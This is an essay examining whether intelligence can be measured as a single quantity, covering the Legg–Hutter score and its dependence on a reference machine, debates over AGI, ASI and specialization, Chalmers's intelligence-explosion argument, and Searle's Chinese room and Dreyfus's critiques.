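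The steps may also have little to do with what people care about. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits. Its weight is then 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), so going from hopeless to perfect at chess can't raise an agent's score by more than that. Mastering a million games of the same complexity would add at most 10^(−295). A defender can reply that an agent able to learn a million complicated games would probably do better in simple environments too. If so, nearly all of the measured gain would come from the simple environments.

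Compute does not appear in the formula. Legg and Hutter left it out deliberately, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. They would also give a high score to an absurdly large table of stored answers if it worked. They consider intelligence per unit of compute important but separate, whereas Achille and Soatto would make it the standard. So even if Legg and Hutter are right that intelligence is one number, an agent's compute does not measure it.

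### A continuum from AGI to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the score to describe what might come after human-level AI. Google DeepMind published the report in June 2026 and later revised it, and Legg and Hutter are among its authors. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. For example, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology.

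AGI and ASI are then regions on a continuum of Legg–Hutter scores, with AIXI at the upper end. Genewein and colleagues argue that the continuum makes exact thresholds unnecessary, as long as AGI and ASI scores differ significantly.

Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute it. This is because finding the shortest program for something requires knowing what all the shorter programs would eventually do, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more compute, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for linear gains. The score would rise smoothly with compute if the algorithms were ideal, but they expect that real systems may have uneven abilities.

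Legg and Hutter defended their uncomputable definition by comparing it to randomness. A random sequence has no pattern of any kind. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, but statisticians can run many tests and look for better ones. Similarly, a test of intelligence could generate environments at random, try the agent in each, and weight the results. Legg and Veness (2011) pursued this approach in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test is not straightforward.

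This is a fair defence of the definition, since a quantity can exist even if we can only estimate it. It gives less support to the idea that actual AI systems lie on a continuum. Genewein and colleagues' description of ASI doesn't need the score, because one can check whether a system beats experts at virtually every task without adding up its results.

The score is also an awkward scale for Genewein and colleagues' forecasts. They consider whether capabilities might grow linearly, exponentially or even hyperbolically, which would mean reaching infinity in a finite time. But the Legg–Hutter score can never exceed 1. An agent that scores 0.6 cannot double its score, so growth on this scale must eventually slow down, however dramatic its effects. Forecasting exponential growth in capabilities requires another scale, which Genewein and colleagues don't provide.

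### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a chess program could be one word long.

In a simple example, there are only three tasks, each with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Agent A succeeds only on task 1, and agent B succeeds only on tasks 2 and 3.

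| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of tasks 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 bits | 3, 1 and 2 bits |
| Score of A | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Score of B | 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375 | 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 |

A is more intelligent than B when measured with the first machine, but switching to the second makes B six times as intelligent as A without any change in either agent.

Such differences are limited. Any universal computer can run another's programs with a translator, so switching computers can't change an environment's complexity by more than the translator's length. But this limit guarantees that A stays ahead of B only if A's lead is enormous. Suppose the translators are 10 bits long in both directions. Switching could then divide A's score by up to 2^10 and multiply B's by up to 2^10, so A is certain to stay ahead only if its score is more than 2^20 (about a million) times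 B's. Translators between real programming languages are much longer than 10 bits.

Legg and Hutter knew that switching to a different reference machine could change which of two agents scored higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be if the reference machine is not restricted. They described an environment where the action AIXI would choose first leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If they then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With a more elaborate construction, they proved that any computable agent, even one that does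 nothing, can come as close as you like to the top score. They called Legg–Hutter intelligence, which Hutter had co-defined, "entirely subjective".

### Natural machines and better agents

One can object that these machines are unnatural, and Leike and Hutter agree, but a natural machine is hard to define. In 2010, Markus Müller tried ranking machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from an accepted standard. Someone would then have to choose the standard, and the limit on length would have to be very strict, because the machine that makes AIXI score badly needs to lengthen ordinary programs by only about 10 bits (2^(−10) is about 0.001).

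Genewein and colleagues note that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but accept that it may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources. That works well for a system that only predicts, because a bad starting point causes a limited number of extra mistakes. It works less well for a system that acts. A man who believes that every restaurant except his usual one will poison him never finds out that he is wrong, and AIXI can get stuck in the same way. Data can correct the agent's beliefs but not the weights in the score, because those are part of its definition.

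Leike and Hutter proved that the weights decide every comparison between agents when all computable environments are included. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, one environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse. A comparison limited to the three tasks in the table could avoid this, since an agent that succeeded on all three would beat both A and B on either machine.

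Genewein and colleagues mention that one could restrict the tasks to those of current or future human interest. One agent could then be better than another at all of them. But people would have to choose the tasks, and Legg and Hutter included every computable environment to avoid that choice.

Whether the scores form a continuum also depends on the machine. With the machine that heavily favours one first action, no agent that follows fixed rules can score between 0.001 and 0.999, so these agents' scores fail Michell's conditions for a continuous quantity, which rule out gaps. Legg and Hutter's original definition can fill this gap because it allows agents that act at random. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between a good first action and a bad one would score about 0.5. But it would do superbly on heads and terribly on tails, which is not what anyone would mean by medium intelligence.

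### Kelly and LeCun against a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) complains in *The AI Cargo Cult: The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that technical people draw intelligence as a single line rising from small animals to geniuses, as if it were loudness in decibels. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes this objection more carefully. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, which is almost exactly Legg and Hutter's summary, but denies that this ability can be reduced to one linear quantity without arbitrary choices. Leike and Hutter's results support that denial because they show that the score requires weights that mathematics alone has not determined.

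Kelly's conclusion is too strong, though. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* found his case unconvincing, and his premise doesn't rule out a machine that is better than people on every dimension anyone cares about. Such a machine would be smarter than people whatever weights one chose. The phrase "smarter than people" is unclear only for machines with uneven abilities, like current models.

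Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and deny that even people are generally intelligent. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that we don't notice how little that is. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with a program that isn't hard to write.

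Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He thinks the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides have a point, but Hassabis's version of generality is little use for measurement, because it would apply to a very slow learner as much as to a fast one.

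Goldfeder and colleagues reject the Legg–Hutter definition as "not feasible", since no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, roughly that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter had already answered that this theorem weights all problems equally, whereas their definition gives simple ones more weight. A scale can also be useful if nothing reaches the top of it, just as the limit set by the speed of light doesn't stop us from measuring speed. The feasibility objection does count against universal intelligence as an engineering goal, which is how Goldfeder and colleagues mostly treat it.

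They prefer specialized systems. AlphaFold predicts protein structures so well partly because its developers designed it for that one job. Training one model on several tasks can help if the tasks have something in common, but it can also make the model worse at each. In their words, the AI that folds our proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". If they are right, the most useful systems will have very uneven abilities, and a single score will leave out the most important facts about them.

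Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless want to measure their own target, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", by one quantity, the speed at which a system learns new tasks. This is close to Chollet's learning efficiency. Measuring this speed also requires a list of tasks and a way to weight them. They say the tasks should be useful, but leave others to define usefulness.

### Chalmers's argument without a measure of intelligence

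In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that the case for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems, does not require a single measure of intelligence. It requires only some capacity that makes a system better at creating systems with even more of that capacity, and that other abilities people care about tend to increase with.

Skill at AI research is the natural candidate. The argument doesn't depend on whether the system can fold laundry, or on how its skill at research compares with a musician's skill at composing. The conditions rule out chess ability. Programmers have made computers much better at chess since Deep Blue, but that improvement doesn't help the computers design chess programs. The conditions also rule out predicting protein structures, which matters much more than chess, because AlphaFold can't use that ability to build its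 successor.

This is a good answer to Kelly. Machines could exceed people in very important ways even if intelligence had twenty dimensions and nobody could combine them.

The answer still depends on measuring that one capacity. Suppose the first system takes 12 months to design its successor, and each later system takes half as long as the one before. The total time, 12 + 6 + 3 + ... months, never exceeds 24, so an endless series of new systems would appear within two years. But if each improvement in research skill is also half the size of the last, the improvements add up to no more than twice the first one. We can't tell whether this is an explosion or a levelling off just by ranking the systems by skill, because we also need to compare the sizes of the improvements.

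A single capacity, such as research, may have a reasonable unit, which is the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work in the same time. A system that replaces 100 researchers does ten times as much as one that replaces 10, at least on projects that people could also do. This unit is far easier to defend than a unit of intelligence in general, though it gets harder to apply once systems do research that no number of people could do.

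Whether other abilities would improve along with research skill is an empirical question that the correlations among benchmark scores can't settle. Chalmers's argument also doesn't require compute to measure the capacity. It is compatible with ten times the compute producing a system that does the work of twice as many researchers or a hundred times as many.

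## The Chinese room: whether more computation can add up to understanding

A system might do the work of a hundred researchers without understanding any of it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the Berkeley philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for taking this possibility seriously. He was attacking what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He had no objection to "weak" AI, which uses computers as a tool for studying the mind.

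### Answering questions in Chinese without knowing Chinese

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people would say he didn't eat it, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because its programmers had given it general information about restaurants.

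Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He recognizes the symbols only by their shapes, and he uses the rules to find which symbols to hand back when he receives certain others. He doesn't know that the people outside are sending in stories and questions, or that the symbols he returns are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

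The argument has four steps:

1. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. Running this program is therefore not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. He could follow the rules of any other program in the same way, so no program is enough.

The last step of Searle's argument is the one that matters for scaling. His room already passes for a native speaker, so its program is already large enough for that, and a larger program is just another one whose rules he could follow. This is a better argument than saying that a trillion operations contain no understanding because one operation contains none. By that reasoning, brains couldn't understand anything, because no single neuron does.

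A related claim is that understanding English is "more of the same" symbol manipulation that Searle performs in Chinese. He finds this claim incredible but admits that he hasn't shown it to be false.

Searle also accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English well, French less well, German less still, and Chinese not at all. He says a computer's understanding "is zero", not partial like his understanding of German. His argument therefore doesn't show that understanding isn't a quantity, just as a statue's lack of blood pressure doesn't show that blood pressure isn't one. If Searle is right, though, compute can't measure understanding, because a program understands nothing whether it performs ten operations or 10^27. Sutskever's argument from good prediction to understanding would also fail, since the room answers as well as a native speaker without understanding Chinese.

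### The systems reply and the robot reply

Many critics answer that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle replies that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

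This reply assumes that one head can hold only one mind. According to *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole asks what happens if people send in questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle or depend on his memories and beliefs. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone else, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nobody understands them.

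Searle thinks it absurd that a man could create a second mind by memorizing rules. He says the only reason to believe in it is that the answers are good, and the argument is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding. He is right that the systems reply gives no independent evidence of understanding. But his own evidence is only about the man, so the exchange leaves step 3 unproven.

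Supporters of the robot reply concede that a program shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, and propose putting the computer in a robot that can see one, pick it up and perhaps cook it. Searle answers that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols, and that the man could control the robot's legs by following rules without knowing that the robot had legs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man in a robot's head is the wrong sort of connection between symbols and the world, and that some other connection might give the symbols meaning. Searle still has a point against strong AI, because anyone who relies on the robot reply has accepted that the program alone isn't enough for understanding.

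Searle adds in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990) that simulating a process doesn't duplicate it. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach can't digest pizza. That is true of digestion, but a computer that simulates adding up a bill does produce the total. Much of the dispute depends on whether understanding is more like digestion or more like addition, and the stomach example can't settle that.

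### A magnet in a dark room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue of *Scientific American* with *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), which constructs a parallel argument about light. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who stands in a dark room and pumps a magnet up and down. By Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black, so the critic concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves.

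He is wrong, because the waves in the room are the same kind of wave as light. They are invisible because his hand moves about 10^15 times too slowly, which makes them far too long and weak for human eyes. He might protest that frequency is irrelevant and that the room already contains everything Maxwell's theory requires, just as Searle says that his room contains everything strong AI requires.

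The analogy shows that being unable to see or imagine understanding in the room is poor evidence that it couldn't be there. It doesn't show that symbol manipulation can produce understanding, and Churchland and Churchland don't claim that it does. They agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they object that he can't know that his general premise is true, namely that syntax (handling symbols by their shapes) is never sufficient for semantics (meaning).

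Maxwell also had positive evidence, because the wave speed he calculated from electrical measurements was close to the known speed of light. No comparable theory predicts how much computation, or what kind, would produce understanding.

Searle replies that the two cases aren't alike. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists can go on investigating, whereas ones and zeros can only cause the next step of a program. They also have no fixed meaning. In the room, he could treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone looking through the window could treat them as stock market predictions. He considers it a logical truth that symbols alone don't have meanings, so he sees nothing for further research to discover.

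A program printed on paper does nothing, but a running computer is a physical machine. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's reasoning by arguing that a recipe is only text and text isn't crumbly, so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Searle had considered the physical machine and dismissed it, because strong AI holds that the hardware doesn't matter and the program could run on beer cans. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks silicon has special powers, but a weaker one to the view that the arrangement of causes produces understanding. A lever can be made of steel or oak, and either way it lifts things because of how its parts are arranged.

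Churchland and Churchland also thought that neural networks escaped the Chinese room because they don't work by applying rules to symbols. Searle has the better argument here. A network's computation consists of multiplications and additions, which a man could do on paper without knowing what the numbers stood for. Language models are neural networks, so if the Chinese room argument works at all, it applies to them too.

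### Speed and size

If the man in the Chinese room did GPT-3's 350 billion operations per token at one per second, without sleeping, each token would take him about 11,000 years. Picturing him with a rule book and baskets of symbols makes the job seem manageable. Nobody has experience of a job this long, which is a reason to be wary of strong intuitions about what such a system could or couldn't understand.

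Searle thinks speed is irrelevant, because a slow thinker is still a thinker. The psychologist Steven Pinker disagrees. He says Searle has slowed thought down until people no longer recognize it, just as the man with the magnet slowed down the waves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in *Fast Thinking* (1987). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, since an animal that can't work out what matters around it in time may not survive. A program that takes a year to recognize an oncoming lorry is useless in traffic, even if it always gets the right answer.

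The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, that wouldn't mean we had never understood our own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding and Dennett about practical intelligence, which is a different thing.

Appealing to speed does little to support measuring intelligence or understanding by total compute. The man in the room and a fast computer perform the same operations and reach the same answers, so their total compute is the same. That total leaves out something important if speed matters for intelligence, and running the room faster won't produce understanding if understanding doesn't depend on speed.

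The scale of the computation is a better reason for doubting Searle. *Searle's CRA and its Implications*, a mailing-list discussion, quotes Dennett as granting that people struggle to see how understanding could come from "just more of the same". Dennett thinks there are strong grounds for believing that it does, and concludes that people should try harder to imagine it. One participant objected that Dennett was assuming that the brain works like a computer running software.

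Searle's example of a larger system is a gym full of people who each do the work of a neuron or a connection between neurons. None of them knows Chinese, and he says the gym doesn't either. Churchland and Churchland point out that a faithful copy of a brain would need at least 10^14 people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They would expect a system that large and carefully organized to think, unless someone showed otherwise. Searle allows that it might think, but not because of its computation, since one man could do the same computation alone, one step at a time.

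The brain understands, even though it is made of a great many parts that don't, which fits Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different." But this doesn't show that computation produces the understanding. Searle thinks brains understand because of their biology, just as plants photosynthesize because of their chemistry, though he allows that some other chemistry might also work.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described the hardest case for Searle. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did, and her speech never changes. If a program can't understand, she must eventually stop meaning anything by her words, but it is hard to say when, and neither her friends nor her doctors could detect the change. Searle can accept this without contradiction, but it makes understanding a strange property, because a person could lose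 it completely without any change in what she does.

### Dreyfus on relevance and skill

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, had a different objection. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that programs built from explicit rules lacked both the vast background knowledge that people have but can't fully put into words and people's sense of which parts of it matter at a given moment.

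Suppose a guest sitting by an open window rubs her arms, and her host gets up and closes the window. He doesn't first consider the colour of the curtains or the price of the chair and reject them as irrelevant. A cyclist leaning into a bend likewise responds to the road without applying a formula. Dreyfus called this kind of skill coping. He drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and thought that people can do this because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in a situation.

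More memory doesn't solve the problem for a program that looks facts up. A thousand facts form about 500,000 pairs, and a million facts form about 500 billion, any of which might matter. Churchland and Churchland report that as researchers gave their programs more knowledge, finding the relevant part in time became harder, and that by the early 1980s faster machines with more memory were bringing smaller gains. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he was criticizing.

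Language models store what they have learned across their parameters, so they don't have to search through it fact by fact. His criticism of rule-based programs therefore doesn't carry over to them directly, but his broader view does apply. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart argued that a neural network would need a humanlike body, with human needs and emotions, to learn from its own experience how to generalize as people do.

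As a prediction about performance, this has been rather inaccurate for written and screen-based tasks. Recent models find WinoGrande easy, though it requires everyday knowledge, and Ho and colleagues' formula puts GPT-5's score at about 93 percent. GPT-6 Astra, which has no body, worked out nearly all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 on one of the two harnesses. Models still have trouble judging relevance, however. In Gema and colleagues' experiments, irrelevant statistics sometimes led Claude Opus 4 to miscount an apple and an orange.

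None of these tests involves physical work, where Dreyfus's prediction is most plausible. Driverless taxis count against the idea that only a living body can cope with traffic. A harder test would be to have a robot make breakfast in kitchens it had never seen while a child ran around. If robots could do that as reliably as people, the prediction would have failed for physical work too.

Dreyfus's claim about the nature of human skill could still be true despite all of this. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search, but a machine can play superb chess without playing it as people do, so its victory is no evidence that grandmasters work by calculation. A defender could also say that language models get their sense of relevance from the writing of people with bodies. That may well be true, but the models have the ability wherever it came from.

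### What benchmarks leave out

Critics of scaling often say that intelligence includes judgement, wisdom, attunement to other people, and skills that particular cultures value, none of which appear in a benchmark score. The usual benchmarks do mostly leave these out, but that doesn't mean nobody could measure them.

Some skills could be measured but have been tested badly or not at all. A junior doctor on a night shift needs judgement to decide when to wake a senior colleague, and a hospital could compare those decisions with what later happened to the patients. Researchers could assess how attuned a listener is by asking people after a conversation whether he had noticed what was worrying them. Traditional navigators in the Pacific find islands by stars and ocean swells, and their errors at landfall can be measured in kilometres. Benchmarks omit such skills largely because their designers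 were interested in other things. These omissions matter to forecasters because a model with excellent scores could do poorly at any of these skills.

For other abilities, we may only be able to rank performances. Twenty people might agree that one funeral speech is better than another without being able to say how much better. Elo ratings would turn their votes into numbers. If 15 of the 20 prefer the first speech, it leads by about 190 points, and if 19 do, by about 510. But the gap measures how much the judges agree, not how much better the speech is. If two speeches were identical except that one got the dead man's name wrong once, the vote would be nearly unanimous. As Michell argued about mental tests, a ranking doesn't establish that there is a quantity behind it.

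Sometimes even the order depends on who is judging. Blunt advice may seem wise in one family and insulting in another. Each family could rank advisers consistently, but a benchmark would have no single ranking of wisdom to report.

A few things people value aren't abilities of the performer. An apology, for example, matters because it comes from the person who did the harm. A stranger who said the same words with the same feeling would not have apologized, however eloquent he was. Testing the words could measure tact, but it couldn't reveal this difference, which depends on who is speaking to whom.

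Consciousness is the hardest case. If attunement requires a felt experience that never affects behaviour, no behavioural test can detect it. Asking the system doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a conversation in which ChatGPT first said that it understood English words and later said that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training text contains plenty of material for both answers. An undetectable experience could still be real, but a critic who defines attunement this way can't test whether other people have it either.

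### An argument that starts from its conclusion

*The Quantitative Assumption*, an online essay by AI Commons, makes the most extreme version of the claim about unmeasurable dimensions. It disputes the sentence "Intelligence is a quantitative property of representational systems", where a representational system is one that works with symbols or numbers that stand for things. The essay argues that such systems can't be in "cognitive contact" with reality itself, because that requires a conscious being, and that "no amount of compute" can take a system from representation to such contact.

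The essay never argues for this boundary. It says that a language model can't get from a sign to the thing it stands for because there is "no one home" to do so, but that is the claim in dispute. Several sections later, it says that the "categorical boundary argument demonstrates" that the quantitative assumption is false, but the argument had already assumed this.

To the extent that it succeeds, Searle's argument could supply the missing support for the claim that only conscious beings are intelligent. But that claim wouldn't show that intelligence isn't a quantity. Some conscious beings could still be measurably more intelligent than others, just as blood pressure can be measured even though only creatures with blood have it.

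The essay also explains the enthusiasm for scaling by placing its supporters at Stage 4 of a model of human development, below a "unitive" Stage 6 at which people perceive what no metric captures. This ranks minds on an ordinal scale, although the essay argues against ranking intelligence on one axis. It also wrongly claims that nobody ever argued for the quantitative assumption, since Legg and Hutter argued at length for treating intelligence as one number. A better complaint would be that many forecasters rely on the assumption without arguing for it.

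The essay connects the assumption that intelligence is a quantity to free ports, corporate government and private ownership of AI. These political conclusions need separate reasons, because calling something a quantity doesn't settle who should own it.

### Which objections change a forecast

Some objections to scaling are worded as philosophy but make predictions that researchers can test. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that regions of the brain have different structures because they solve different problems, whereas leading AI models mostly repeat the transformer design for text, images and sound. He recommends building systems from specialized parts, which implies that such systems should do better with the same data and compute. Seol notes that an older design made for images did well with much less data than transformers needed. A supporter of Sutton could answer that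 more data made up for the missing structure.

| Objection | Does it lower a forecast of performance? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Searle: no program is enough for understanding | No | No test score, because he assumes perfect answers |
| Dennett: a mind that is too slow isn't intelligent in practice | Yes, for tasks with deadlines | A system that answers in time |
| Dreyfus: a sense of relevance requires a body | Yes | Bodiless systems that cope in unfamiliar situations |
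| Dreyfus: human skill is not rule-following | No | Evidence about how people perform |
| Seol: different functions require different structures | Yes | A uniform network that matches specialized ones for the same data and compute |
| AI Commons: only conscious beings can reason about reality | Not unless consciousness affects performance | No test score |

Searle's argument doesn't support the prediction that a language model will fail in unfamiliar situations, because the room he describes never fails. People often use his conclusion this way, saying that the model will fail because it doesn't understand what it is doing. They are using "understanding" to mean an ability to handle new cases, and they can test whether a model has that ability.

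A hospital that wants a model to translate consent forms into Chinese could compare the model's errors with those of a bilingual nurse, including errors on rare phrases and unusual procedures. If the model makes more mistakes, the hospital has a good reason to keep using the nurse, whether or not the model understands the forms. If the two are equally accurate, Searle would still say that only the nurse knows what the forms mean. He might be right, but that wouldn't change a forecast of the model's error rate.
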